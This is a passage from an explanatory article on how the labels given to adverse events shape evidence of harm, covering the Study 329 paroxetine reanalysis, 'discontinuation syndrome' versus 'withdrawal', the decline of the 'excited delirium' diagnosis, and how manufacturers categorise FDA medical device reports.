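Checking the listings against the original forms was much harder. The forms for all 275 patients ran to about 77,000 pages, and GSK let the team view them only through a remote desktop that showed one page at a time and did not allow printing. The team spent about a thousand hours on 93 of the forms. These belonged to the 85 patients the company's report listed as withdrawn and to eight others known to have become suicidal. At least a thousand pages were missing, with no obvious pattern.

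On those 93 forms, the team found events that had never reached the company's listings.

| | Paroxetine (31 forms) | Imipramine (40 forms) | Placebo (22 forms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events on the forms | 159 | 257 | 77 |
| Events in the company's listings | 136 | 240 | 67 |
| Share missing from the listings | 14% | 7% | 13% |

The company lost almost the same share of events for paroxetine as for placebo, which suggests carelessness more than selective omission. But 12 of the 23 missing paroxetine events were psychiatric, the type of harm in dispute.

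The team also reclassified the reasons patients withdrew. During the eight weeks and the short taper off the pills, the company had put six paroxetine patients under a catch-all heading, "intercurrent illness", and none under suicidality. After reading the forms, the team replaced the catch-all with specific reasons and counted five withdrawals for suicidality on paroxetine, two on imipramine and one on placebo.

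Published accounts of the trial give different numbers of suicidal patients, mainly because they are based on different documents. Le Noury and colleagues compare the three counts. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures, and the final one gives the probability, by Fisher's exact test, that chance alone would split the cases between paroxetine and placebo at least this unevenly.

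| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour | Paroxetine (93) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) | Paroxetine rate ÷ placebo rate | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keller and colleagues, 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4.7 | 21% |
| Company's report, 1998 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 6.5 | 7% |
| Le Noury and colleagues, 2015 | 11 | 4 | 2 | 5.1 | 2% |

Paroxetine patients had about five times the placebo rate of these events in both the 2001 article and the reanalysis, so recoding did not create the difference. It raised the number of cases, which made chance a less likely explanation, and gave them a name that readers would recognise. With only one or two cases among placebo patients in each row, the true ratio could be much smaller or larger.

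The reanalysis has weaknesses, including several that the research team lists. The team did not measure how often its coders agreed. It ran no statistical tests on harms because it knew of no valid way to interpret such tests. Its count includes events from the taper, while the company's covers only the eight weeks of treatment, so part of the rise from seven to eleven comes from a longer period of observation. The team also names three cases that another coder might classify differently. Two of its members had been paid experts or witnesses for people suing GSK over paroxetine.

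### The investigators' reply

Keller and nine of his co-authors replied in the BMJ in January 2016. On the coding, they mainly complained that the critics had judged a 1990s trial by a later standard, since MedDRA did not exist when they did the study. This is a fair defence of the company's report, which the company finished a few months before MedDRA's first general release. It is a weaker defence of the 2001 article, because by then they knew what "emotional lability" covered, as their own text explained, and they could have put "suicidal" in a table without MedDRA.

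Keller and colleagues also object that the critics did not choose the 93 forms at random, and that only one of the two people who read them was trained in MedDRA. Without a random sample, the 14% figure for missing events may not hold for the other patients. The sampling has little effect on the count of suicidal patients, which the critics took from the company's own report on the whole trial.

According to the reply, the reviewers knew which treatment patients had received, but Le Noury and colleagues state that they did all their coding blind. The coders may have worked from blinded sheets and still recognised some patients. One coder, David Healy, had been a witness in court cases about paroxetine, and the team had already picked out the eight suicidal patients from the company's report. The team has posted its worksheets online, so anyone who suspects that this affected the codes can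 check each one.

The strongest point in the reply by Keller and colleagues is that an FDA analysis found no statistically significant increase in suicidality in Study 329 taken alone. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.42 to 33.21, so the trial is compatible with paroxetine more than halving the risk and with it multiplying the risk by 33. A trial of 275 people was unlikely to settle a question about rare events. Settling it required pooling many trials from several companies, which had used different words for such events.

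### Outside experts reclassify the cases

GSK began re-examining suicidality across six paediatric trials of paroxetine in late 2002, according to *Efficacy and Treatment-Emergent Suicidality With Paroxetine* (2011). In May 2003 the FDA received data suggesting an increased risk, and in July it asked the makers of other antidepressants to repeat GSK's analysis on their own trials.

The companies searched their databases for text fragments such as "suic", "overdos" and "self harm". Staff who did not know which treatment a patient had received picked out the possible cases, and the companies wrote a short narrative of each. Searching for text meant they did not have to rely on dictionary codes. But "emotional lability" contains none of the fragments, so the search could find patients coded that way only if the company had kept the investigator's original words.

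An early FDA review covered 22 short trials with 4,250 young patients. It counted suicide-related events in 74 of the 2,298 who took a drug (3.2%) and 34 of the 1,952 who took a placebo (1.7%). But the companies had classified the events themselves, and FDA officials doubted that they had all used the same criteria.

The FDA therefore turned to Columbia University, where Kelly Posner and colleagues organised a new classification. The companies supplied 427 events from 25 trials. Posner's group removed details that might reveal the treatment or the company's own label, then sent each event to three of nine outside suicide specialists, who chose among eight categories.

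| Kind of event | Categories |
|---|---|
| Suicidal | Suicide; suicide attempt; preparation for an attempt; suicidal thoughts |
| Not suicidal | Self-injury without any wish to die; other events, such as accidents |
| Uncertain | Self-injury with unknown intent; too little information |

Specialists could put cases in the uncertain categories instead of guessing at a patient's motive, and analysts could calculate the results with and without those cases.

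Posner and colleagues published the results in 2007. The specialists found 26 possibly suicidal events that the companies had missed and rejected 12 that the companies had counted. They also used the label "suicide attempt" about half as often as the companies had. Because the companies had erred in both directions, their errors are hard to explain simply as manufacturers playing down harm, at least by the time the FDA was watching. The specialists agreed closely with one another, with a coefficient of 0.89 out of a possible 1.

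When the FDA pooled the reclassified trials, young people taking an antidepressant had about twice the risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Keller and colleagues quote a risk ratio of 1.96 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98), close to the 1.85 from the early review's raw counts. Reclassification barely changed the estimate, but it made the result much harder to dismiss as a product of the companies' labels.

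In 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, for antidepressants in children and adolescents. The agency put the average risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour at 4% on a drug and 2% on placebo, and noted that nobody in the trials had died by suicide. The drugs' effect on the number of suicides remains in dispute. In *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* (2026), Pies and Dawson accept that there are legitimate concerns about young patients but argue that the evidence shows no increase in completed suicide among them. Their conclusion is compatible with the finding on suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

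The warning was more than ten years old when the BMJ reanalysis appeared. Experts interviewed for Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* did not expect the reanalysis to change prescribing. The classification at Columbia mattered far more to patients than the recoding of one trial.

### Was it only one company?

Emma Maund, who worked with Schroll on the review of coding in trials, led a 2014 study of nine placebo-controlled trials of duloxetine, an antidepressant made by Eli Lilly. Her team obtained the full trial reports from the European Medicines Agency. They searched the tables, patient listings and narratives for suicidal events, then tried to match each patient across all three. Six of the trials used COSTART and three used MedDRA.

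Suicides were easy to find in every part of the reports. Suicide attempts appeared in the tables too, although the tables mixed confirmed attempts with provisional diagnoses. Suicidal thoughts and preparations were harder to find because the dictionaries lacked specific terms for them, COSTART more so than MedDRA. One narrative described suicidal thoughts that appeared in neither the tables nor the listings.

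So the problem was not limited to SmithKline Beecham or to private dictionaries, since COSTART was the FDA's own list. It was milder in the duloxetine trials, though, because a reader of Lilly's tables could at least see that patients had attempted suicide, whereas a reader of the Study 329 table had to know what "emotional lability" meant. Nine trials of one drug cannot show how common either form of the problem was across the industry.

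Journal articles can also omit events that have already been coded, which a better dictionary would not prevent. Le Noury and colleagues cite a comparison of trial summaries with journal articles for 142 studies of six psychiatric drugs. The articles left out 94 of the 151 deaths and 8 of the 15 suicides reported in the summaries.

### The article today

New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported its data on young patients. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, which recounts the case, slightly misstates the disputed label as "mood lability" instead of "emotional lability".

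In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle a wider set of civil and criminal charges. According to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, these included unlawful promotion of Paxil for adolescents, for whom the FDA had never approved it, and an allegation that the company helped prepare and distribute a misleading article.

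The journal attached no notice to the article for another 13 years. In August 2025 George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who had represented families of children who died by suicide after taking Paxil, sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, to force a retraction. On 30 September the journal attached an expression of concern, which warns readers about an article while the editors review it. Murgatroyd and Jon Jureidini, one of the researchers behind the reanalysis, believe the lawsuit prompted the notice, but the journal has not explained the timing. The journal also did not specify the concerns in the notice, which Peter Doshi, a BMJ editor who founded the RIAT initiative, called "devoid of detail".

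A judge dismissed the lawsuit on 24 March 2026 without considering whether the article was misleading. According to the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026), Murgatroyd had no standing to sue. The consumer law he relied on lets people sue over goods they bought in order to test them, but the judge found that he had bought the article for a book he was writing. The judge also held that an article about Paxil, unlike Paxil itself, is not a consumer good.

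The judge dismissed the lawsuit without prejudice, so Murgatroyd may file again. He told Retraction Watch, in *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*, that he was looking into it. The journal's review was still open then, and the journal has not retracted the article. In 2025 it was charging $41.50 for a copy, which still had "emotional lability" in its table.

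## "Discontinuation syndrome" and "excited delirium", two names that manufacturers promoted

"Emotional lability" was one company's coding term, and the harm it did was in that company's tables. Other names spread much more widely. Psychiatrists use "antidepressant discontinuation syndrome" for the symptoms some people get when they stop taking an antidepressant. Pathologists used "excited delirium" to explain why agitated people died suddenly, often while police officers were restraining them. Both terms were in print before any manufacturer is known to have promoted them, but a drug company helped to spread the first and a weapons company helped to spread the second.

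### A second name for withdrawal

By the mid-1990s, doctors were reporting a growing number of patients who felt ill after stopping a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), the group of antidepressants that includes fluoxetine (Prozac), sertraline (Zoloft) and paroxetine. Typical symptoms were dizziness, nausea, anxiety and sensations like electric shocks. British regulators called these "withdrawal reactions" and had warned prescribers about withdrawal reactions to paroxetine in 1993, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2002), the record of the UK Parliament.

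Massabki and Abi-Jaoude (2020), in *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor 'discontinuation syndrome' or withdrawal*, searched three databases for "discontinuation syndrome", the rival term to "withdrawal". They found it in a single article from 1993 and then not again until 1997, when the Journal of Clinical Psychiatry published a supplement on the subject. The supplement came out of a closed symposium called "SSRI Discontinuation Events", held in Phoenix, Arizona, on 17 December 1996. Eli Lilly, the maker of Prozac, paid for both through an unrestricted educational grant, which formally leaves the content to the recipients.

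In the supplement, a panel of seven doctors proposed a definition. Symptoms belonged to the syndrome if nothing else explained them and they began after the patient suddenly stopped the drug, missed doses or, less often, reduced the dose. They were generally mild and short-lived, and went away quickly if the patient restarted the drug or took a similar one. Doctors could minimise them by reducing the dose gradually or by using a drug that the body clears slowly, which among the SSRIs meant fluoxetine.

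The panel distinguished the syndrome from alcohol or barbiturate withdrawal, which can cause convulsions and death and comes with a craving for the drug. It worried that the public saw antidepressants as addictive, citing a survey in which 78% of about 2,000 people thought so. But the supplement also told doctors to ask patients about the symptoms, and warned that doctors could mistake them for a return of the depression.

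The subject came up again in April 1997 at a Geneva symposium that Lilly also sponsored. The published summary, *Discontinuation of Antidepressant Therapy*, lists two members of the Phoenix panel and a Lilly research physician among the speakers. In 2006 the same journal published another supplement, based on a meeting funded by Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant venlafaxine. One of its articles argued for dropping the term "withdrawal" because it confused patients who already feared addiction.

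Massabki and Abi-Jaoude count 183 publications that used "discontinuation syndrome" for antidepressants between 1993 and 2018, with marked growth after each supplement. The timing suggests that the sponsorship helped spread the term, but not by how much, because doctors were also prescribing far more SSRIs in those years and would have written more about stopping them under any name. The numbers are also small, about seven publications a year.

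### Lilly's mixed interest

Drug companies don't usually pay to publicise the fact that people can feel ill when they stop taking a type of drug, but Lilly had a reason to. *Background to the CPMP Position Paper on Selective Serotonin Uptake Inhibitors* (2000), from the European Medicines Agency (then called EMEA), explains that fluoxetine (Prozac) leaves the body so slowly that it effectively tapers itself. The symptoms therefore looked mainly like a problem with competing drugs. Stanfel's *Eli Lilly and Company* describes Prozac's sales growth slowing by mid-1996 as Zoloft and Paxil (paroxetine) took some of its market share.

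Lilly had a different interest in the wording. Prozac was also an SSRI, and its sales would suffer if patients came to think of SSRIs as they thought of benzodiazepines, tranquillisers that many people had found very hard to give up. "Discontinuation" let Lilly draw attention to its rivals' weakness without attaching "withdrawal" to the whole class. This account of Lilly's motives is inferred from its commercial position, but its advertising is consistent with it. According to Social Audit's *Wheels within wheels*, Lilly told doctors that Prozac could help "on stopping therapy and when occasional doses are missed".

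Wyeth's venlafaxine is one of the antidepressants most likely to cause these symptoms, so the company could not use them to make competing drugs look worse. Its only possible gain was from the milder word, "discontinuation".

Lilly also funded a trial, published in 1998, that compared the three leading SSRIs. Three of its five authors worked for the company. For about a week, the investigators secretly substituted placebo for the pills of patients who were established on fluoxetine, sertraline or paroxetine. They counted anyone who gained at least four symptoms on a checklist as having the syndrome. About 60% of the patients on sertraline or paroxetine met that threshold, compared with 14% of those on fluoxetine.

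Social Audit, a British campaign group whose founder Charles Medawar was a leading critic of the drugs, objects that the one-week limit guaranteed this result. It estimates that after a week, patients on fluoxetine might still have had around 80% of the drug in their bodies, while patients on the other drugs had almost none left. Although the trial was a fair test of a short interruption, it was a poor test of what happens when someone stops taking fluoxetine for good.

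A second Lilly trial followed 96 patients for six weeks after a sudden stop, and the investigators reported no cluster of symptoms suggesting a discontinuation syndrome. Social Audit complains that this time they asked only general questions and left patients to volunteer symptoms. The investigators also treated the 37 patients who dropped out in distress as having relapsed. Social Audit is a hostile source, but the first trial supports its complaint about the questions, because that trial recorded both the symptoms patients volunteered and those they reported when asked about specific ones. These are some of the first trial's figures for the 59 patients whose paroxetine was interrupted.

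| Symptom | Patients who volunteered it | Patients who reported it when asked from a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Dizziness | 29% | 50% |
| Nausea | 29% | 40% |
| Headache | 17% | 34% |
| Nervousness | 16% | 34% |
| Worsened mood | under 10% | 45% |

The gap is widest for mood, probably because people who have been depressed tend to assume that feeling low is their own problem and don't think to report it as an effect of the pills. An investigator who waits for patients to bring up symptoms will mostly count dizziness and nausea.

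### Regulators refuse the change

Manufacturers also tried to get the new term into official use. In March 1998 the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines reviewed withdrawal from SSRIs, prompted by an article by Medawar that likened the drugs to benzodiazepines. Its minutes record that someone had objected to "withdrawal reaction" because it implied addiction, and had suggested "discontinuation reactions" instead. The committee agreed that "it would be inappropriate to change medical terminology in this way".

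When Medawar asked for the papers, the Medicines Control Agency (1998) sent him the minutes and most of its assessment report, but removed 14 pages containing the manufacturers' submissions and its discussion of them. It explained that companies normally expect such exchanges to stay private and that one had explicitly asked for confidentiality. Outsiders could therefore see that the committee had rejected the word, but not who had proposed it or how hard they had pushed for it.

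EMEA was more open two years later, when its scientific committee recommended that product information throughout the European Union use "withdrawal reactions". "Some marketing authorisation holders" (companies licensed to sell a drug) had proposed "discontinuation reactions" instead. The committee sent drafts to the eight companies concerned and considered their comments, but kept the older word. Its paper was not legally binding.

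Both committees still accepted much of the companies' argument. The British one found no sign that patients on SSRIs raised their own doses or went to great lengths to get the drugs, as some people on benzodiazepines did. EMEA wanted the product information to say that most withdrawal reactions are mild and that the evidence did not suggest SSRIs cause dependence. It also exempted fluoxetine from the advice to taper, which gave Lilly an advantage over its rivals even though it had lost the argument about the name.

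### Is "discontinuation" the better word?

Supporters of the newer term, "discontinuation syndrome", want to keep these symptoms apart from addiction. Someone who feels dizzy after stopping paroxetine rarely craves it or neglects work and family to get it. If "withdrawal" makes people think of heroin, some may refuse a drug that would help them, or stop it in a panic. This is a serious argument because untreated depression is dangerous.

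Massabki and Abi-Jaoude reply that the panel's definition does not distinguish the syndrome from withdrawal, because withdrawal symptoms in general also follow stopping or reducing a drug and ease when it is restarted. They cite a comparison in which 37 of 42 withdrawal symptoms had been described for both SSRIs and benzodiazepines. "Discontinuation" is also inaccurate, since people can get the symptoms from lowering a dose without stopping the drug. Critics dislike "syndrome" too, because it suggests a disorder in the patient instead of a normal reaction to coming off the drug.

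Critics' most important objection to the term "discontinuation syndrome" is that choosing a word to worry patients less interferes with informed consent, because patients are entitled to weigh the risk for themselves. In one survey of 1,829 people who had taken antidepressants, only 1% remembered being told about withdrawal effects when they got the prescription. The survey recruited people through advertisements and relied on memory, so the true figure may well be higher, but even a figure several times higher would mean that most patients were not told.

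Massabki and Abi-Jaoude go too far when they argue that antidepressants can cause dependence under DSM-IV, the American psychiatric manual of the time, because withdrawal is one of its criteria. The manual required at least three of the seven. EMEA's solution seems better than either side's. It kept the ordinary word "withdrawal" and added a sentence explaining that withdrawal reactions alone do not imply dependence. This reassures patients as much as "discontinuation" does, without hiding anything from them.

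British psychiatry moved towards that position in 2019. The Royal College of Psychiatrists adopted "withdrawal" in a position statement. It also asked that patient information and the guidelines of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, do more to recognise that some people have severe and lasting symptoms. According to PsychiatryOnline, an earlier British guideline had used both words, as "discontinuation/withdrawal symptoms". NICE had described the symptoms as "usually mild and self-limiting over about 1 week". In October 2019 it amended this to say that experiences vary widely, and that some people have more severe symptoms that last for months.

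The newer term is still used elsewhere. *Development of Obsessive-Compulsive Symptoms Following Abrupt Discontinuation of Venlafaxine* notes that DSM-5, the current American manual, lists antidepressant discontinuation syndrome. The paper adds that usage has shifted towards "withdrawal". In Canada, Alberta's medical regulator, CPSA, was still using the DSM-5 term in *Deprescribing antidepressants* in November 2026.

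### How many people get symptoms?

The first systematic review of withdrawal from these drugs appeared only in 2015, according to the editorial *Antidepressant withdrawal*, whereas almost 200 meta-analyses of whether newer antidepressants work came out between 2007 and 2014. In 2019 James Davies and John Read published a review that put the incidence of withdrawal at 56%, with nearly half of those affected calling it severe. The Royal College and NICE changed their advice that year. Two larger reviews have since produced lower figures.

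*Incidence of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms* (Henssler and colleagues, 2024), published in The Lancet Psychiatry, pooled 79 studies, of which 44 were randomised trials and 35 were observational. They covered 16,532 patients who stopped an antidepressant and 4,470 who stopped a placebo. At least one symptom appeared in 31% of the antidepressant group and 17% of the placebo group. People who stop a placebo have no drug to withdraw from, so their symptoms reflect ordinary illness, expectation or returning depression. Subtracting the placebo rate left about 15%, or one patient in six or seven. Severe symptoms affected 2.8% of patients after an antidepressant and 0.6% after a placebo.

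The 31% and the 17% come from different sets of studies, so subtracting one from the other could mislead. When Henssler and colleagues used only randomised trials that had both groups, the difference fell to 8%. Commenting on the review, Glyn Lewis and Gemma Lewis of University College London put the true figure at roughly 8–14%, with severe withdrawal at about 2% (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2024).

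Michail Kalfas, Sameer Jauhar and colleagues published the other review, of 50 randomised trials with 17,828 participants, in JAMA Psychiatry in July 2025. In the 11 trials that used a standard symptom checklist, people who had stopped an antidepressant had on average one more symptom after a week than people who continued it or stopped a placebo. The average was below the checklist's threshold for a clinically significant syndrome. Dizziness was the most common symptom, affecting about 6 more people in every 100. In five trials of people with depression, stopping was not associated with worse mood, so the reviewers concluded that depression appearing later is a sign of relapse. Imperial College London's *Results from largest review of its kind on antidepressant withdrawal symptoms* (2025) includes a call to change official guidance.

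An average is a poor guide to how badly the worst-affected people fare. An average of one extra symptom per person could mean that everyone gets slightly dizzy, or that seven people in eight notice nothing and the eighth has eight new symptoms.

Moncrieff, Hobday and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal*, went back to the 62 groups of patients behind the 31% figure in the Lancet Psychiatry review. Their main criticisms concern the studies themselves:

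- In the studies that reported it, patients had taken the drug for an average of 23 weeks, and in about half of those studies for less than three months. Half of British users have taken antidepressants for over a year. Withdrawal appears to be more common and more severe after long use.
- The most common observation period was two weeks, which can miss symptoms that start late.
- Only 16 of the 62 were designed mainly to study withdrawal. In 52, the figures came from general reports of adverse events, open questions, doctors' judgement or an unspecified method.
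- Studies with definite or probable industry funding supplied 96% of the participants.

They also found that 947 people had been counted twice. For severe withdrawal, 11 of the 19 studies had not measured severity. The reviewers had instead counted patients who left the trial or had an event that met the regulatory definition of "serious". A person could be too dizzy to work for a month and not be in either group.

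Only five studies, with 601 participants, had systematically asked everyone about withdrawal symptoms. In those, 55% had at least one symptom. The uncertainty range is wide, from 31% to 81%, and nobody subtracted a placebo rate, which would also rise if investigators read out a checklist. Davies and Read, whose earlier figure was 56%, were both on the team.

The short-treatment criticism also applies to the JAMA Psychiatry review. In reactions collected by the Science Media Centre (2025), one expert praised the review's quality but said that more data on long-term users were still needed. The two large reviews are probably a reasonable guide for someone who has taken an antidepressant for three months, but nobody knows the risk with any precision for someone who has taken one for ten years.

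The disagreement over mood has the most practical consequences, because a patient who feels low after stopping and is told it's a relapse will probably go back on the drug, perhaps for years. A later study in Psychotherapy and Psychosomatics contradicts the JAMA Psychiatry reviewers. It found that surges of anxiety and low mood during tapering are generally withdrawal, and that accompanying physical symptoms such as dizziness help doctors tell it from relapse, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Emotional distress when stopping antidepressants appears to be due to withdrawal*. The symptoms usually disappear after a while, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Stopping antidepressants can trigger withdrawal symptoms* (2026). One study won't settle the matter, but the 1998 paroxetine figures suggest the same thing, since 45% of those patients felt their mood worsen within about a week.

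### Excited delirium, from Miami to the Taser

Charles Wetli, a medical examiner in Miami, and the psychiatrist David Fishbain brought "excited delirium" into modern forensic use in 1985. In the Journal of Forensic Sciences, they described seven recreational cocaine users who became paranoid and violent. The users were forcibly restrained and suddenly stopped breathing, generally within minutes or at most an hour. Five died in police custody. The cocaine in their blood averaged about a tenth of the level found in fatal overdoses.

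Wetli and Fishbain thought that cocaine had caused a delirium that could kill even at low doses of the drug. But one would also expect low cocaine levels if restraint, rather than cocaine, had killed these people. Seven cases with no comparison group were not enough to tell which explanation was right.

Wetli soon badly misjudged a related set of cases. In the late 1980s he suggested that a combination of cocaine and sex had killed a series of Black women in Miami. His superior, Joseph Davis, re-examined the deaths and concluded that the women had been murdered. The police came to suspect a serial killer.

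The diagnosis of excited delirium predates Taser International (now Axon), which was founded in 1993, but the company had a strong interest in its use. When a man dies after officers have shocked him, held him face down and handcuffed him, a medical examiner must choose among several possible causes. The manufacturer may face a lawsuit if the examiner attributes the death to the shock, whereas a finding of excited delirium attributes it to a condition the man already had.

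The company promoted the term to the people who made that choice. National Public Radio reported in 2007 that the company was sending medical examiners hundreds of pamphlets on how to recognise excited delirium after a death. Physicians for Human Rights, an advocacy group that investigated the term in 2022, says the company also gave out free copies of a book on the syndrome at conferences. The company also paid researchers who supported the diagnosis to work as consultants and expert witnesses.

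Some of those researchers then helped give the term professional standing. In 2009 a task force of the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) concluded that excited delirium was a real syndrome, with signs that included great strength and insensitivity to pain. The task force's paper did not disclose that at least three of its 19 members had financial links to Taser International. Readers needed to know about those links, even though these members were a minority and there is no evidence that the company wrote any of the text.

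Taser International also sued Lisa Kohler, the medical examiner of Summit County, Ohio, who had named its weapon as a factor in the deaths of three men. The company argued that her findings had no scientific basis. In 2008 a judge agreed and ordered her to remove the word "homicide" and references to the weapon from her rulings. An appeals court upheld the decision the next year. Jeffrey Jentzen, then president of the National Association of Medical Examiners, said the lawsuit came close to intimidation.

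The company says that its weapons deliver too little current to stop a heart in the way critics suggest, and that it is entitled to challenge a medical examiner who gets the science wrong. In 2017 it told Reuters that its weapons had been involved in 24 deaths, 18 from falls and six from fires started by a spark. Reuters had found 1,005 deaths in the United States after police used a Taser. Coroners or medical examiners had named the weapon as a cause or contributing factor in 153 of them, and excited delirium featured in at least 276.

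These figures do not show that Tasers caused most of the deaths. Many of the people had also taken drugs, suffered from heart disease or been held down, and no one can test whether a person would have survived without one of these factors. That uncertainty is a reason to list every plausible factor on the death certificate, including those involving the police or their equipment.

### A review of the deaths, and the loss of support

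*The role of restraint in fatal excited delirium*, published in 2020 by Ellen Strömmer and colleagues, compared people who died with people who survived in 168 cases of excited delirium or the closely related "agitated delirium" from the scientific literature. Restraint was present in 90% of the deaths. More forceful restraint, such as tying a person's hands and feet together, was more strongly associated with death. The researchers found no evidence that excited delirium kills people who are not restrained, and concluded that when a death followed aggressive restraint, asphyxia from the restraint was the more likely explanation.

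The comparison has a weakness, because officers restrain the most violent and unwell people most forcefully, and some of them might have died anyway. Published case reports are also a small and unusual selection of all such deaths. It is harder to explain away a second finding, that doctors tended to write "excited delirium" when the patient had died and "agitated delirium" when the patient had lived. If doctors choose the name partly because the patient died, the name can't explain the death.

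Medical organisations abandoned the term over the next three years. The American Psychiatric Association rejected it as too vague in December 2020, a few months after police killed George Floyd. One officer had wondered aloud about excited delirium during the killing. The American Medical Association opposed it as a diagnosis in 2021. In March 2023 the National Association of Medical Examiners said it did not endorse the term and told its members to certify the underlying cause of the delirium instead. ACEP withdrew its 2009 paper that October.

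California passed the first state law against the term in the same month. Coroners may not put it on a death certificate, police officers may not use it in an incident report, and courts may not admit it as a diagnosis or cause of death in civil cases. Officers can still describe what they saw, such as sweating or shouting. The law also covers "hyperactive delirium", "agitated delirium" and "exhaustive mania", so that people can't keep using the diagnosis under another name. This precaution was sensible, because ACEP had already published a report on "hyperactive delirium with severe agitation" in 2021.

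The breadth of the ban creates a problem for doctors. Delirium is real and dangerous, and some people arrive in emergency departments overheated, confused and fighting. Doctors need a name for that state when they treat it, but not one that is also used as a cause of death.

### What the names changed

"Discontinuation syndrome" makes a harm sound milder, while "excited delirium" attributes a death to a condition in the person who died. Some critics say "AI psychosis" similarly locates the cause of harm in chatbot users. The evidence that the name itself had an effect is much stronger for "excited delirium" than for "discontinuation syndrome".

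The term used for antidepressant withdrawal often did not match the strength of the warning. British regulators said "withdrawal" throughout, yet in 1996 their staff described the symptoms as rare. They relied on doctors' reports, which amounted to between 3 and 30 per 100,000 prescriptions. This rate is misleading because most prescriptions go to people who are not stopping the drug. By July 2003, after analysing clinical trials, the regulators' best estimate was that 25% of patients had symptoms on withdrawal of paroxetine, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2004).

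The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update* still uses the term "discontinuation symptoms", but its warning is blunter than the one NICE used to give. It says that up to half of patients may have these symptoms after long-term use and that some have reported them lasting for months.

So the way investigators asked about symptoms seems to have affected the counts far more than the name did. The name may still have influenced what doctors told their patients, or how readily they blamed a relapse. Such an effect is plausible, and the 2006 supplement recommended the term as a way to ease patients' concerns. But none of the studies described here tested whether patients or doctors act differently when they read one word instead of the other, though such an experiment would be inexpensive.

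Of the official rulings on excited delirium, the Ohio case is the clearest evidence of a manufacturer's influence, since the company sued and a court changed the recorded causes of three deaths. But it shows the effect of litigation more than of the name, because the judge's order removed the weapon from the death certificates and would have done so whatever other cause they listed.

Maryland provides better evidence about the classification of deaths. Its former chief medical examiner, David Fowler, testified for the defence at the trial of the officer who killed Floyd, and hundreds of doctors then called for a review of his office's work. The state had independent pathologists re-examine 87 deaths that followed restraint, with three reviewers for each. The audit, which the attorney general published in May 2025, reported that all three reviewers judged 36 of the deaths to be homicides.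 Fowler's office had classified those 36 as accidental, natural or undetermined, and had cited excited delirium in nearly half of the 87 deaths.

In this setting, "homicide" means that another person's actions led to the death, and does not imply a crime. The choice between "homicide" and "accident" still matters, because a prosecutor is much less likely to investigate a death that the medical examiner has called an accident. The audit can't show that the label caused each misclassification, because an office reluctant to blame the police might have found another explanation. It also doesn't show that Taser International influenced these rulings. Medical examiners across the country received the company's pamphlets, but it is not known whether the pamphlets changed anyone's mind in Maryland.

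Juries did not always accept such explanations. At the Floyd trial, Fowler attributed the death mainly to heart disease, with drugs and exhaust fumes as possible contributors, and called the manner of death undetermined. The county's own medical examiner had ruled it a homicide, and the jury convicted the officer of murder. The jurors had also seen a bystander's video, and most of the families in Maryland had no such video.

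## Medical device reports at the FDA and aviation reports at NASA

When a medical device harms someone in the United States, the company that made it generally files a report with the FDA and classifies the event as a death, an injury or a malfunction. The company has a financial stake in which category it chooses. In aviation, by contrast, pilots can report dangerous mistakes to NASA, where the analysts who choose the categories neither sell aircraft nor punish pilots.

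### What the manufacturer decides

Suppose a surgical stapler, which cuts tissue and closes it with staples, jams during an operation, and the hospital tells the manufacturer. The manufacturer must report to the FDA if the stapler may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or would be likely to if it jammed again. It has 30 calendar days after learning of the event, or five working days if the public needs urgent protection from substantial harm. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA's database does not show which reports had the shorter deadline.

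Thirty days is long by international standards. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a comparison of five regulators, gives the European limit as 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. China requires notice of a death within 24 hours.

Importers and some health facilities must also report, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily, but manufacturers file the vast majority of reports. According to FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the agency receives more than two million reports a year, and since 1999 it has published them in a database called MAUDE.

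Besides the event type, the manufacturer picks codes for what went wrong with the device and for what happened to the patient. The 2025 lists had about 900 device codes and 1,100 patient codes, so they are much coarser than MedDRA, the drug-safety dictionary. The manufacturer also describes the event in its own words, and the FDA publishes this description after removing personal details and trade secrets.

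If the company chooses the wrong category, it normally corrects the error itself by sending a follow-up report. The FDA can demand more information, but its *Device Adverse Event Overview* warns that reports "do not undergo extensive validation or verification". A hospital that disagrees with the manufacturer can file its own report, which MAUDE stores as a separate record, leaving the manufacturer's version unchanged.

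### Deaths filed as injuries and malfunctions

The event type matters because death reports are the only ones the FDA routinely reviews in full. If a company files a death as a malfunction, the report is one of millions that may never get a full review.

*Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (2021), published in JAMA Internal Medicine, measured how often reports involving a death are not classified as deaths. The researchers used software to search MAUDE reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for phrases such as "patient died" or "patient expired". They then read a random sample of 1,000 reports that the reporter had not classified as deaths, and others they selected using 62 terms associated with death.

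The software picked out 290,141 reports. Reporters had filed 151,145 of them as deaths and the other 138,996 as injuries, malfunctions or "other", or had left the category blank. The researchers estimated that 23% of this second group, about 31,552 reports, described a patient's death. Adding these to the reports filed as deaths gives roughly 183,000, 17% of which were not filed as deaths. This 17% is a better measure than the 23% of how many deaths the category misses.

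Some of those reports may have been filed correctly. A company must choose "death" if the device may have contributed or if nobody knows why the patient died, but not if the device clearly had nothing to do with it. In 2018, for example, Medtronic filed a malfunction report about an insulin pump whose user had died. The company later said stroke and pneumonia had killed the patient. Medtronic may well have been right, but it was judging its own product, and a report filed as a malfunction gives the FDA less reason to check.

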